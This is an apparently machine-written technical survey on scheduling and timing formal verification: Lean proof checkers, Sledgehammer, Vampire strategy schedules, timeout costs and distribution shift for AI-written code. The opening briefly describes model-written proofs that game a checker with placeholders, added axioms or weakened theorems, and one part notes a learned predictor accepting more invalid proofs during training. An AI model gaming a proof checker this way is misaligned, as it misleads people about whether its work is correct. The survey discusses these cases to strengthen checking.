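Compiling successfully isn't enough to show that a machine-written proof is sound. The file might contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, add a convenient axiom, or prove a weaker theorem than the one requested. AXLE's `verify_proof` looks for these problems but doesn't recheck every declaration in the kernel. SafeVerify and Comparator do, which also protects against code that inserts unchecked declarations into Lean's environment. Xin and colleagues compared the three on 1,000 requests from AXLE's users:

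| Checker | Median time (s) | Requests per second | Finished within 600 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` | 0.97 | 0.43 | 100% |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 | 0.107 | 99.9% |
| Comparator | 95.7 | 0.026 | 93.8% |

For 10,000 such requests, `verify_proof` would need about six and a half hours and Comparator about four and a half days. The two gave the same result on all 938 requests that Comparator finished, but accepted only 58 of them. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often `verify_proof` would accept a bad proof, especially one written to deceive it.

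### What happens to slow proofs

Milikic and colleagues also used Lean to train a model that writes proofs. At each training step, the model generated 1,024 candidate proofs and received a reward for those that Lean accepted. With a limit of 60 seconds per proof, checking took about 420 seconds, or 40% of the step's time.

In a sample of 24,576 candidates, 870 timed out. Milikic and colleagues rechecked these with a limit of 600 seconds:

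| Result with 600 seconds | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Valid | 463 |
| Invalid | 334 |
| Still unresolved | 73 |

Of the candidates that finished within the original time limit, 63.9% were valid, compared with 58.1% of those that finished only under the longer limit. A timeout was therefore only weak evidence that a proof was invalid.

Reducing the limit to 13 seconds shortened the checking stage to about 90 seconds, but the resulting model solved 59.8% of the test problems on its first attempt, compared with 62.4% for the model trained with the longer limit.

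### Predicting the verdict instead of the time

No published model appears to predict how long Lean will take to check a given proof, but some predict related quantities. LeanProgress, which Milikic and colleagues cite, estimates how many proof steps remain. Lu, Kong and colleagues estimate how much time a particular kind of rewrite will save, using the median saving from earlier pairs of long and short proofs.

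Milikic and colleagues use two language models to predict whether Lean will accept a proof. The first classifies the proof as valid or invalid. If it predicts "valid", the second predicts the goals and error messages that Lean would output. The system predicts that Lean will accept the proof only if both models predict that it is valid.

The system was right on 87.8% of 68,932 proof attempts. It processed 3.48 attempts per second on one graphics processor, about four times as fast as the 64 Lean workers. But the benchmark left out attempts that timed out, so this accuracy doesn't cover the slowest proofs.

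A predicted verdict can help decide which proof attempts to check first, but it can't replace the check. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, only 9% of the attempts were valid. Milikic and colleagues grouped the attempts by problem and looked at the groups that contained a valid proof. Checking the attempt predicted most likely to be valid found a valid proof in 57.2% of these groups, compared with 47.9% for a random attempt.

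During training, Lean and the predictor ran at the same time. Training used the Lean verdicts that arrived within about 90 seconds, which covered about 43% of candidates, and predictions for the rest. This shortened each training step by 31% and produced a model that solved 62.2% of the test problems on its first attempt, almost the same as with Lean alone. However, the share of invalid proofs that the predictor accepted rose from 17.8% to 28.9% during training.

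A model of checking time could predict heartbeats from much of the same data. Its inputs would probably need to include which tactics a proof calls and how many cases they create, and developers might have to retrain it after upgrades. Lu, Kong and colleagues took 194 competition proofs that worked with one Mathlib version and found that only 140 still worked ten versions later.

### How Sledgehammer divides its time

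Isabelle's Sledgehammer uses automatic provers to find a proof that Isabelle can then replay. *Sledgehammering Without ATPs* (Desharnais-Schäfer and Blanchette, 2025) lists its main components. A relevance filter picks facts from Isabelle's libraries, and a translation module converts them and the goal into a form that external provers accept. If a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer removes unnecessary facts and reconstructs the proof in Isabelle.

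*From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) explains that Sledgehammer filters facts because an Isabelle session may contain thousands of them, which would overwhelm the provers. But if the filter leaves out a fact that the proof needs, giving the provers more time won't help. Sledgehammer therefore has to divide its time among different selections of facts, as well as among provers and settings.

Isabelle's Sledgehammer runs provers in short time slices. Each slice runs one prover with particular settings, a set number of facts and one way of translating the problem. Blanchette, one of Sledgehammer's developers, describes a greedy schedule, based on a large-scale evaluation, that can give one prover several slices. Isabelle's change log shows work on this new slicing in early 2022. By default, he says, the time limit is 30 seconds and there are 24 slices on four processor cores, or 48 on eight, so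 each core runs six slices of about five seconds. Sledgehammer stops by default once it has four proofs to show.

*Seventeen Provers Under the Hammer* (Desharnais, Vukmirović and colleagues, 2022) compares 17 provers on goals from Isabelle. The accompanying data set, which has the same title, contains separate experiments on the number of facts and on different translations, with 5,000 problems in each group.

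After a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer must choose a proof step that Isabelle can replay quickly. According to *Reconstructing veriT Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2019), Sledgehammer tries several Isabelle tactics for up to a second each and suggests the fastest one that works. If all fail, it tries to build a more detailed proof.

A slightly longer proof search can save time overall if it makes the replay faster. *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2025) had Sledgehammer work out which specific values a proof uses for the variables in each fact. This added 312 milliseconds to an average Sledgehammer run of about 35 seconds, but cut the average time for `metis`, a common replay tactic, by 84 milliseconds, to about 137. The time saved therefore exceeds the time added once Isabelle has processed the proof four times.

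Sledgehammer can also finish proofs that another search has started. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) uses a model to search for a proof step by step. If that fails, it ranks the unfinished proof states and sends the best few to Sledgehammer, since these are often simpler than the original goal.

### Learning a schedule for Vampire

Vampire, one of the provers that Sledgehammer can call, has its own strategy schedules, including one made for Sledgehammer. According to *The Vampire Diary* (2025), Vampire has more than 200 options and behaves so chaotically that even experts often fail to guess which settings will work. Its developers therefore use a tool called Spider to build schedules from many test runs.

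Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda (2024), in *Regularization in Spider-Style Strategy Discovery and Schedule Construction*, explain and test the method:

1. Pick a problem that no strategy in the collection has solved, and try random settings until one solves it.
2. Adjust the settings one at a time to solve that problem faster.
3. Run the resulting strategy on all the problems and record the results.

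They repeated this for 20.1 days on 120 processor cores, mostly with short time limits. The final 1,096 strategies, many of them weak on their own, together solved 6,796 of 7,866 problems.

A greedy algorithm then builds the schedule. Such algorithms usually add, at each step, the slice that solves the most new problems per second. In a hypothetical example, strategy A solves 40 problems within one second and 60 within ten. Strategy B solves 50 within two seconds, including 30 of A's first 40. The algorithm starts with A for one second. It adds B next because B would solve 20 new problems in two seconds, while A would need a ten-second run to solve 20 more.

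The table shows how many problems Vampire solved in about two minutes with schedules from different stages of the search:

| Time spent finding strategies | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (default strategy) | 4,264 |
| 2 hours | 5,403 |
| 1 day | 6,197 |
| 20.1 days | 6,449 |

These figures are optimistic for new problems, because the schedules were tested on the problems used to build them. To measure how well schedules generalise, Bártek and colleagues also build them from a random subset of the problems and test them on the rest.

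A single strategy can overfit. Tuning a strategy to solve one problem faster reduced the total number of problems it solved by 16% on average. Resetting options to their defaults wherever this made little difference to the speed turned the loss into a 9% gain.

*A Higher-Order Vampire (Short Paper)* (2024) also offers some evidence that schedules carry over to new problems. A schedule built from one problem library also helped Vampire solve more problems from other sources.

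### From an SMT timeout to a Lean proof

A verifier can also send an obligation to a proof assistant when SMT solvers fail. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that change over time, such as robots and vehicles. A language model proposes a mathematical function meant to show that the system is stable or avoids unsafe states. The function must satisfy several conditions, and each becomes an obligation.

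The routing rule first checks whether an SMT solver can express the obligation. If not, the obligation goes straight to Lean. For the others, the rule chooses SMT or Lean according to the type of obligation and what the solvers support. Obligations sent to SMT have a limit of 30 seconds, and the next step depends on the result:

| SMT result | Next step |
|---|---|
| Unsat | Accept the obligation as proved |
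| Sat | Return the counterexample to the language model, which proposes a new function |
| δ-sat (a slightly weakened query has a solution) | Try Lean |
| Timeout | Try Lean |

A second language-model agent writes a proof in Lean and revises it using the error messages. It has up to six rounds and 900 seconds per proof obligation, and it can't change the theorem.

One obligation in the paper contains cos x₁, which Z3 and Yices don't support. dReal supports it but requires finite bounds on the variables, which this obligation lacks. The remaining solver, cvc5, timed out. The Lean agent succeeded on its third attempt, using the fact that 1 + cos x₁ is never negative.

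LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 systems, compared with 57 using only SMT and 60 using only Lean. Cao and colleagues then kept the functions for those 81 systems fixed and compared three ways of checking their 296 obligations. The times are averages over the systems each method verified.

| Method | Polynomial systems (41) | Average time (s) | Other systems (40) | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
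| SMT only | 41 | 1.65 | 18 | 8.30 |
| Lean only | 30 | 511.99 | 34 | 638.44 |
| Routing | 41 | 2.49 | 40 | 239.05 |

Routing necessarily verifies all 81 systems, because Cao and colleagues selected the systems it had already verified. The comparison is more informative about SMT and Lean. SMT was much faster on the systems it could verify, but Lean verified 21 that SMT couldn't. The Lean times include the agent's attempts to write proofs, so they are much longer than the time needed to check a finished proof.

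SMT proved 253 of the obligations. Of the 43 that went to Lean, 21 had first failed with SMT, 19 were sent there by the rule, and three had no SMT form. With SMT alone, raising the time limit from 30 to 900 seconds increased the number of verified systems only from 58 to 59.

Trying SMT first is worthwhile even if it rarely succeeds. If Lean would take 400 seconds, a 30-second SMT attempt saves time on average when it has more than a 7.5% chance of success. Sending the 19 obligations directly to Lean saved at most nine and a half minutes of solver time in total, so predicting SMT failure improves the rule little for obligations that SMT can express.

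The feedback given to the Lean agent made a much larger difference. Cao and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback on 26 obligations for which the agent's first proof had failed. The agent repaired one proof when it was told only that the proof had failed, 17 when it was given Lean's raw error messages, and 21 when it was given a structured report of the error type, its location and the remaining goal. The average time per obligation fell from 874 seconds with the least feedback to 407 with the structured report.

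## Setting timeouts and dividing a budget over many obligations

A tool that can estimate runtimes still has to decide how long to run each obligation, which one to run next and when to give up. All three decisions can use the same curve, F(t), which is the chance that a run gives a conclusive answer, valid or invalid, within t seconds. The survival curve, 1 − F(t), is the chance that the obligation is still unsettled at time t.

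### What a time limit costs

A run uses processor time at a given moment only if it hasn't finished by then. The expected cost of a run with limit L is therefore the area under the survival curve up to L:

∫₀ᴸ (1 − F(t)) dt

This assumes that the solver runs until it finds an answer or reaches the limit. If it sometimes stops early and returns "unknown", the run takes less time, and the integral should use the probability that the solver is still running.

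In an invented example with 1,000 obligations, a solver settles 800 after 0.5 seconds each, 100 after 8 seconds and 20 after 80 seconds, and it never settles the other 80. With a limit of 10 seconds, the expected time per obligation is 0.5 × 1 + 7.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.2 seconds, so the whole batch takes 2,200 seconds and yields 900 answers. Raising the limit to 100 seconds adds 20 × 70 = 1,400 seconds for the runs that finish and 80 × 90 = 7,200 for those that don't. The extra 8,600 seconds yield only 20 more answers, at 430 seconds each.

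| Period (s) | Processor time (s) | New answers | Seconds per new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 500 | 800 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 to 8 | 1,500 | 100 | 15 |
| 8 to 10 | 200 | 0 | – |
| 10 to 80 | 7,000 | 20 | 350 |
| 80 to 100 | 1,600 | 0 | – |

The average time per answer does not show this increase. With a limit of 100 seconds, the batch takes 10,800 seconds for 920 answers, or about 12 seconds each, which looks low even though the last 20 answers account for most of the time.

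A developer who has only used a 10-second limit has no data on the survival curve beyond 10 seconds. Running all 100 unfinished obligations for longer would provide it, but a random sample takes less time. If the developer continues 25 of the 100 up to a 100-second limit and five finish at 80 seconds, an unfinished obligation has an estimated 20% chance of finishing by 100 seconds. The survival curve therefore falls from 0.1 at 10 seconds to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 at 100 seconds. The Kaplan–Meier estimate multiplies the survival chances of successive periods in this way. The sample takes 5 × 70 + 20 × 90 = 2,150 seconds of running time, about a quarter of what continuing every run would take. It has to be random because continuing only the runs that look promising would make the estimate too optimistic.

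### Choosing a limit from past runs

Healy and colleagues chose the time limit for Where4's solvers by looking for the point where more time adds few answers, which they call the "Peter Principle Point", a term from earlier work on theorem provers. They ran each of the eight solvers for up to 60 seconds per goal and recorded when it returned "valid", "invalid" or "unknown". For each solver, they then found the time by which 99% of these responses had arrived. This ranged from 7.35 seconds for veriT to 9.69 seconds for Z3 4.3.2, so they set the limit to 10 seconds for all eight.

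The limit this method gives depends on how long the trial runs last. In the invented example, trial runs of 60 seconds would produce 900 answers, 99% of them within 8 seconds. Trial runs of 100 seconds would produce 920 answers, 99% of them within 80 seconds. The method also doesn't account for runs that never finish. With 8 hopeless obligations instead of 80, it would give the same limits, even though continuing from 10 to 80 seconds would take 98 seconds per new answer instead of 350.

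A limit based on the time spent per additional answer avoids both problems. If an answer is worth v seconds of processor time, the tool should extend the limit as long as it spends less than v seconds per additional answer. In the example, the tool should stop at 8 seconds if an answer is worth 300 seconds, and at 80 seconds if an answer is worth 400.

The value of resolving an obligation depends on what happens if it stays unresolved. Suppose processor time costs 5 cents an hour and an unresolved obligation takes an engineer ten minutes at $60 an hour, or $10. Running the verifier for 430 seconds costs less than a cent, so the longer limit is clearly worthwhile. If the code instead goes back to a language model that can write a new version for a cent, the two costs are similar. When the total budget is fixed, the processor time should be compared with what it could achieve on other obligations.

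### Preferences over runtimes

*Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) generalizes this kind of reasoning. It starts with an example in which algorithm A solves 99 of 100 problems in one second each and runs on the last for ten days without solving it. Algorithm B runs for ten days on each of the same 100 problems and solves none. Almost anyone would prefer A, but A's average runtime could still be higher, because its last run might need a century to finish, while each of B's might have needed only a few more minutes.

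Graham and colleagues prove from six assumptions about reasonable preferences that an algorithm's score must be the average of a utility function. This function gives each run a value that never rises with its runtime and is lowest when the run reaches the limit. If a solution is worth v dollars and each second costs α dollars, a run that succeeds after t seconds is worth v − αt, and one that reaches the limit κ is worth −ακ. Scoring solvers by their average runtime up to the limit amounts to setting v to zero, which, they point out, would mean that solving the problem has no value.

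They also criticise penalised scores such as PAR-2 because the penalty factor is arbitrary and a longer limit alone can improve a solver's score. In the invented example, raising the limit from 7 to 9 seconds lowers the total PAR-2 score from 3,200 to 3,000 seconds because 100 obligations no longer time out. PAR-2 scores from tests with different limits are therefore hard to compare.

A utility function can also represent an uncertain deadline. Suppose an answer is useful only if it arrives before the deadline, and the only information about the deadline is its mean, κ₀ seconds. The paper recommends the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions, which here gives a utility of e^(−t/κ₀) for a runtime of t seconds. If the only information is the deadline's rough order of magnitude, one possible result is a utility that halves whenever the runtime doubles.

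One practical advantage is that capped runs are enough to estimate a solver's average utility. Runs far beyond the limit would have had almost no utility anyway, so their exact length doesn't matter. The paper gives an upper bound on the total time needed for an estimate that is within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ:

m · u⁻¹(ε/2), where m = (ln(2/δ)/2) · ((2 − ε)/ε)²

Here m is the number of runs, and u⁻¹(ε/2) is the time limit for each run, the point at which the utility has fallen to ε/2. With the utility e^(−t/10), ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means 666 runs of up to 30 seconds each, or at most about five and a half hours. The bound holds even if the solver's true average runtime is infinite. The result only supports comparing solvers by their utility, so it doesn't help a planner estimate how long it would take to run every obligation to the end.

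The choice of utility function can change which solver is best. Graham and colleagues used recorded runs of 972 settings of the SAT solver minisat on 20,118 formulas. They picked the best setting for each of four utility functions and then scored it with the other three. In the worst case, the chosen setting achieved 63% of the utility of the best setting for that function. So a team that tunes its solver for quick interactive checks may need to tune it again for overnight runs.

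### Time limits while tuning

Tuning a solver also requires a time limit for each trial of a new setting. A limit that is too short provides too little information, while one that is too long wastes time on bad settings. *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2023) compares a simple procedure that uses one fixed limit with one that adapts the limit, and finds that the choice of fixed limit greatly affects how long tuning takes.

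*Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown, 2025) improves a later adaptive method, COUP, which keeps an upper and a lower bound on the average utility of each setting and does more runs of the settings that could still be best. Trial runs start with a limit of one second, and COUP doubles the limit when it detects that the limit is too short. A run that reaches the limit κ has a true utility between 0 and u(κ), so counting it as u(κ) overstates the average by at most u(κ) times the share of unfinished runs. If u(κ) is 0.37 and 10% of the runs are unfinished, the error is at most 0.037, and a longer limit can't change the ranking of two settings whose averages differ by more than that.

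The researchers tested COUP on four SAT solvers and 20 sets of formulas, with 96 hours of tuning for each combination. It did about as well as SMAC, a widely used tuner that gives no guarantee of how close its result is to the best one. The test covered only SAT formulas and used a 60-second limit when checking the final settings.

### Which obligation gets the next slice

A single limit treats all obligations alike. A tool with a separate curve for each obligation can instead divide its time into slices and decide after each slice which obligation to run next.

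The best choice follows from comparing two slices for different obligations. Slice X gives an answer with probability p_X and takes c_X seconds on average, and slice Y has p_Y and c_Y. Running X first delays Y's answer by c_X seconds, if there is one, which adds p_Y · c_X to the expected waiting time. Running Y first adds p_X · c_Y. X should therefore go first if p_Y · c_X < p_X · c_Y, which is the same as

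p_X / c_X > p_Y / c_Y

In other words, the next slice should go where the tool expects the most conclusive answers per second. For an obligation that has already run for a seconds, the rate for a slice of q more seconds is

(F(a + q) − F(a)) / ∫ₐᵃ⁺𐞥 (1 − F(t)) dt

where the integral runs from a to a + q. Both the chance of an answer and the expected time depend on the run having lasted a seconds already, but this factor, 1 − F(a), appears in both and cancels.

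Queueing theorists call this the Gittins policy. *Robust Gittins for Stochastic Scheduling* (2025) states almost the same rule, which is to compare all jobs and slice lengths and run the slice with the highest ratio. If the distributions are known and the jobs are independent, the policy minimises the expected sum of completion times. If exact runtimes are known, the rule becomes shortest remaining time first, as *Performance of the Gittins Policy in the G/G/1 and G/G/k* (2023) notes. With several processors, the policy runs the highest-ranked jobs, one on each.

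Comparing all slice lengths matters because a curve can be flat for a while and then rise. *The Gittins Index* (2025) gives a formula for the chance that a job finishes in its next unit of time. In the invented example, an obligation that has run for 0.5 seconds has no chance of finishing in the next few seconds. But a slice of 7.5 seconds has a 50% chance of finishing it, since 100 of the 200 remaining obligations finish at 8 seconds. A tool that looked only one second ahead would give up on all 200.

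The rule can also fail when the budget is about to run out. Suppose ten seconds are left. One obligation has a 30% chance of finishing after exactly two seconds, and another has a 90% chance of finishing after exactly ten. The first has the higher rate, at 0.15 answers per second to the second's 0.09, but running it leaves only eight seconds, which is too few for the second. This hardly matters for a large batch, because it affects only the last few slices.

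A bigger practical problem is that the rule assumes a solver can stop after 10 seconds and continue later from the same point. An operating system can suspend a process, but the process still takes up memory, so a tool can't suspend thousands of large queries. If the solver has to start again, extending the 100 unfinished runs from 10 to 80 seconds takes 8,000 seconds instead of 7,000. Each start may also add a fixed overhead, such as loading a library. *Optimal Schedules for Parallelizing Anytime Algorithms* (2011) shows that when restarting a randomised search has a fixed overhead, it is better to run for longer before restarting. The same reasoning favours longer time slices.

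Several solvers can also be tried on the same obligation. Their time slices are then not independent, because once one solver succeeds, the others are no longer needed. *New Techniques for Algorithm Portfolio Design* (2012) describes a greedy algorithm much like the one that builds Vampire's schedules. Its schedule takes at most four times as long in total to solve the training problems as the best possible schedule. Guaranteeing a factor below four is NP-hard, so a practical algorithm is unlikely to offer a better guarantee.

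All these results depend on a reasonable estimate of F. *Scheduling jobs with unknown size distribution in a M/G/1 queue* (2026) studies the case where the scheduler must estimate the distribution of job lengths. Rare long runs make this distribution hard to estimate for proof obligations. In the example, only 2% of the obligations finish at 80 seconds, and a sample of 50 has about a 36% chance of containing none of them.

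### Stopping hopeless runs without approving them

A predictor is most useful for the obligations that are still running after the first few seconds. In the invented example, 100 remain after 10 seconds, and only 20 will finish. Suppose a filter stops 60 of the 80 runs that won't finish, but also stops 5 of the 20 that would. Continuing the others to 100 seconds takes 15 × 70 + 20 × 90 = 2,850 seconds and gives 15 answers, which is 190 seconds per answer instead of 430 without the filter.

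The filter saves 5,750 seconds and loses five answers, or one answer for every 1,150 seconds saved. It is worth using if an answer is worth less than 1,150 seconds. Stopping 65 runs at random would also save time, but the expected time per answer would stay at about 430 seconds.

For a single obligation, the decision depends on its chance p of finishing at 80 seconds. Continuing to 100 seconds takes 70p + 90(1 − p) = 90 − 20p seconds on average. If an answer is worth v seconds, continuing is worthwhile when

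p > 90 / (v + 20)

p has to exceed 20% when v = 430 and 8.8% when v = 1,000. The filter therefore needs accurate probabilities. With v = 1,000, a predictor that ranks obligations correctly but gives 5% where the true chance is 15% would stop runs worth continuing.

The 65 obligations that the filter stops have no verdict, so the tool must never count them as proved. It should label them and the 20 that reach the time limit "unresolved", a category separate from "proved" and "refuted". A mistake by the filter can then, at worst, lose a proof that a longer run would have found. If the tool approved obligations because they were predicted to be easy, a mistake could mark faulty code as verified.

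Recording why each obligation is unresolved is also useful. One that the filter stopped after 10 seconds may merit a longer run when machines are idle, while one still running after 100 seconds with three solvers may need a code change or a hint. A tool can also pass such obligations to a proof assistant, as LLM2Cert does. Treating every unresolved obligation as refuted would keep faulty code out, but it would also reject correct code whose proof is slow.

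### Programs that need every obligation

So far we have counted each answer separately, but a program is verified only if all its obligations are proved valid. Solvers can prove most goals and still leave most programs unverified, as in the Why3 examples.

If one failure is enough to send a program back, the tool should look for that failure first. Suppose obligation A fails with probability q_A and takes c_A seconds on average, B has q_B and c_B, and the two are independent. Checking A first costs c_A + (1 − q_A) · c_B on average, since B runs only if A passes. Checking B first costs c_B + (1 − q_B) · c_A. The first order is cheaper when

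q_A / c_A > q_B / c_B

The obligation with the highest chance of failing per expected second should run first. Suppose A fails 10% of the time and takes 1 second, while B fails 50% of the time and takes 20 seconds. Their rates are 0.1 and 0.025 failures per second, so A should go first even though B is much more likely to fail. Starting with A takes 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 seconds on average, compared with 20 + 0.5 × 1 = 20.5 seconds when starting with B.

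An obligation's rate depends on how it fails. If the solver finds a counterexample as quickly as it finds a proof, in 0.5 seconds, a 10% chance of failure gives a rate of 0.2 per second. If every failure is instead a timeout at 30 seconds, the average time is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.45 seconds and the rate is only 0.03 per second. Obligations likely to produce counterexamples quickly should therefore run early.

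The outcomes of obligations from the same program are often correlated. A wrong loop invariant can make several fail, and an obligation that passes makes the others more likely to pass. A tool could update the remaining obligations' probabilities of passing after each result and use them to choose which to try next.

To choose between programs, the tool can divide the expected time to check each one by the chance that all its obligations pass, and start with the lowest result. The pair A and B has a 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% chance and an expected time of 19 seconds, or 42 seconds per verified program. A program with 20 obligations that each take 0.5 seconds and pass 99% of the time has an 82% chance and an expected time of 9.1 seconds, or 11 seconds per verified program, so it should go first. The same approach can be used to decide when a long run is worthwhile. In the earlier example, the additional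 8,600 seconds verify 20 programs if the 20 slow obligations are the last ones missing in 20 different programs, but none if each belongs to a program that also contains a hopeless obligation.

Stopping at the first failure is a poor choice when the remaining results are useful. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train language models with a reward based on the share of obligations that a program satisfies, weighted by type, plus a bonus for complete verification. Computing this reward requires a result for every obligation. The extra checking appears to be worthwhile. Their largest model produced verified programs for 93.5% of held-out code-generation tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, compared with 71.0% for the same model trained with a pass/fail reward. The graded reward still shows which attempt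 came closest when every attempt at a task fails, whereas a pass/fail reward gives them all the same score.

### Fixed limits and caches in AI training

This training system doesn't predict runtimes. It gives each verifier call a fixed limit of 30 seconds for Dafny and 90 seconds for Nagini, a verifier for Python. Nagini gets more time because it must first start a Java virtual machine and translate the program into another verification language. The system treats a timeout as a failure to verify, so a correct program that needs 31 seconds in Dafny doesn't get the verification bonus. According to Ma and colleagues, timeouts are the only source of randomness when their environment checks a given program.

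To reduce verification time, the system keeps Nagini processes running between calls, which makes each call roughly ten times faster. It also stores results during each training step and reuses them when a model submits exactly the same program again.

Ma and colleagues found that verification was not the bottleneck. With their largest model, a training step on DafnyBench took about an hour on 32 GPUs. Updating the model took just over half of that time and generating text about a third, which leaves at most a sixth for computing rewards, including verification. Because the verifiers run while the model is generating other attempts, lowering their time limit would not shorten the step.

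Even by a rough upper estimate, running Dafny costs little next to 32 graphics processors. A step has at most 32 tasks with 8 attempts each, and every attempt has up to 20 turns, which makes 5,120 turns. If each turn included one Dafny call that ran for the full 30 seconds, the calls would take about 43 hours of processor time, and 43 verifiers running in parallel could complete them in an hour. The DafnyBench programs in the proof-writing task are also short, and half of them have at most 31 lines.

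In the Lean experiments by Milikic and colleagues, by contrast, checking took up more of each training step, and a shorter timeout saved time. Runtime prediction is probably more useful when programs are large, when checking can't overlap with generation, or when the code already exists and only verification remains.

A cache could also store results for individual obligations. Suppose a model submits a program with 20 obligations five times and changes two obligations between submissions. Checking everything each time takes 100 solver calls, while reusing the results for unchanged obligations takes 20 + 4 × 2 = 28. Why3 does something similar across sessions by computing a "shape" for each goal, which helps it recognise goals it doesn't need to prove again.

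A cache must compare everything that the solver receives, including the axioms. Otherwise, it could reuse a proof that depended on an axiom the model has since removed. The stored result should also include the time limit and solver version. A proof of the same formula remains valid when the limit changes, but a query that timed out after 10 seconds might succeed in 60.

### Asking a language model whether to retry

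*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model make some of these decisions. As in LLM2Cert, the model proposes a mathematical function and an SMT solver checks it. Here the function is a barrier certificate, which proves that a system can't move from its starting states into unsafe ones.

Before it calls a solver, the system tests each proposed function on 5,000 sample points and rejects it if any point violates a condition. This test takes little compute. Unlike a learned filter, it rejects valid functions only because of rounding errors, since every rejection requires a specific violation.

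The language model also chooses the solver. If the solver times out, a prompt gives the model the solver's name, the time limit, the system's equations and the proposed function. The model then decides whether to retry with more time or whether the function is too complex to verify. If it retries, it also sets a multiplier for the time limit, with 1.5 and 2.0 as examples. The prompt contains no runtimes from similar problems, so the model has to base its decision on the formulas and whatever it learned about solvers in training.

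With Claude Sonnet 4, the complete system solved 90 of the 100 benchmark problems, while a single prompt solved 41. But the system also adds retrieval of similar problems and repeated refinement, and Taheri and colleagues didn't test the retry decision separately. They report that the solvers often timed out on the unsolved problems. A much longer SMT time limit hardly helped in LLM2Cert, so retrying with more time may rarely help on such problems.

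A natural baseline for predicted timeouts would be a rule that doubles the limit after every timeout. If a proof needs T seconds and the first limit is shorter than that, the failed attempts take less than 2T seconds in total, so the proof finishes within 3T seconds. With a multiplier of 1.5, the bound is 4T. Both bounds hold without prediction, but only for obligations that the solver can eventually settle.

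Repeatedly doubling the time limit wastes time when most obligations will never finish. In the invented example, rerunning the 100 unfinished obligations with limits of 20, 40 and 80 seconds would take 14,000 seconds and give 20 answers, or 700 seconds per answer. Going straight to 80 seconds would take 400 seconds per answer. A language model's retry decisions would be useful if they took less time per answer than either approach without losing many answers. This could be measured by logging the model's decisions and running a random sample of the obligations it gave up on for longer.

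## Whether predictors trained on benchmarks carry over to AI-written code

The rules for dividing machine time all depend on F, the chance of an answer within t seconds, and a tool has to estimate F from past runs. The predictors described so far were trained mostly on competition libraries and on finished programs that people had published. AI systems, by contrast, submit many drafts that fail, add assertions the solver doesn't need, propose unhelpful loop invariants, and send the verifier nearly the same file many times.

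Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the training data and the inputs a model is later used on. Nobody seems to have published a test of a benchmark-trained selector on obligations from AI-written code. But there is some evidence about what these obligations look like and how well selectors perform under other kinds of shift.

### Three changes at once

Formulas generated from AI-written code can differ from those in the benchmarks, for example by containing more assertions. A predictor then has to extrapolate from training formulas that may have little in common with them.

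The share of obligations that are false, or that no solver can prove, can also change. In the earlier example of 10,000 obligations, one in ten reached the 60-second limit, and the batch took about 19 hours. If three in ten reach it, the batch takes about 52 hours, even if the predictor correctly identifies which formulas are difficult.

A change in this share also alters what a warning means. Suppose a filter flags 90% of hopeless obligations and 5% of the others. If 5% of the training obligations were hopeless, 49% of the flagged ones were. If half of the new obligations are hopeless, 95% of the flagged ones are. When the share rises from s to s′, the odds that a flagged obligation is hopeless become

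new odds = old odds × [s′ / (1 − s′)] / [s / (1 − s)]

A team can estimate s′ by running a small random sample of obligations for longer, then correct the filter without retraining it. This works only if the filter still flags the same fraction of hopeless obligations as before, and the same fraction of the others.

Finally, the solver can change, which makes even the training measurements out of date. For example, some proofs broke when Verus moved to a newer version of Z3.

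### What agents send to Verus

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) recorded how often AI agents call a verifier. Its 849 tasks come from eight verified Rust systems, including operating systems and storage software. Each task gives the model the code and specification of one function, and the model has to write a proof that the verifier, Verus, accepts. The models worked either in a general coding agent or in a specialised one that picks a proof technique for each error.

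| Model | General agent: tasks proved | Verus runs per task | Specialised agent: tasks proved | Verus runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 7.4 | 41% | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 6.4 | 56% | 13.7 |
| Sonnet 4 | 64% | 10.9 | 58% | 30.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 10.4 | 67% | 24.1 |

In the general agent, Sonnet 4.5 made about 8,800 Verus runs and finished 688 proofs, or one for every 13 runs. It needed only a single run for 21 of them. A benchmark built from published projects contains the final version of each proof and none of the failed ones. (Each run covers a whole function, so many of the obligations in a failed run may still be valid.)

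The mix of obligations also depends on the model and the agent. With the general agent, the final file had syntax errors in 38% of o4-mini's tasks but 0.9% of Sonnet 4.5's. A file that Verus can't parse produces no solver queries. Moving Sonnet 4.5 to the specialised agent more than doubled its number of runs. A predictor fitted to one team's logs could therefore become outdated when the team switches models, even if the team keeps working on the same code.

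Finished AI proofs also differ from human ones. The lines Sonnet 4.5 added had a median overlap of 6.5% with those human experts wrote for the same task. Its successful proofs added a median of 24 lines, compared with 9 for the human proofs. In one example, 16 of 21 lines were unnecessary because Verus could derive the result from a library lemma. Each unnecessary assertion adds an obligation, usually an easy one, and terms that can trigger more quantifier instances. But it could also speed up the proof by shortening the solver's search, so the effect on runtime is hard to predict.

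Automated search can produce even more near-copies. *Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (Vakil Ghahani and Kapritsos, 2026) describes ProofSaX, which repairs failing Dafny lemmas using fixed rules instead of a language model. It generates expressions that might trigger a useful quantifier instance, adds them to copies of the lemma, and checks up to 200 copies in parallel. For one lemma with 1,024 expressions, checking was fastest with 64 expressions per copy, which makes 16 copies. Some proofs need two expressions together, so ProofSaX also tests pairs. One simple way to cover every pair is to divide the 1,024 expressions into 32 blocks of 32 and put each pair of blocks in its own copy, which takes 496 copies.

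### True invariants that still time out

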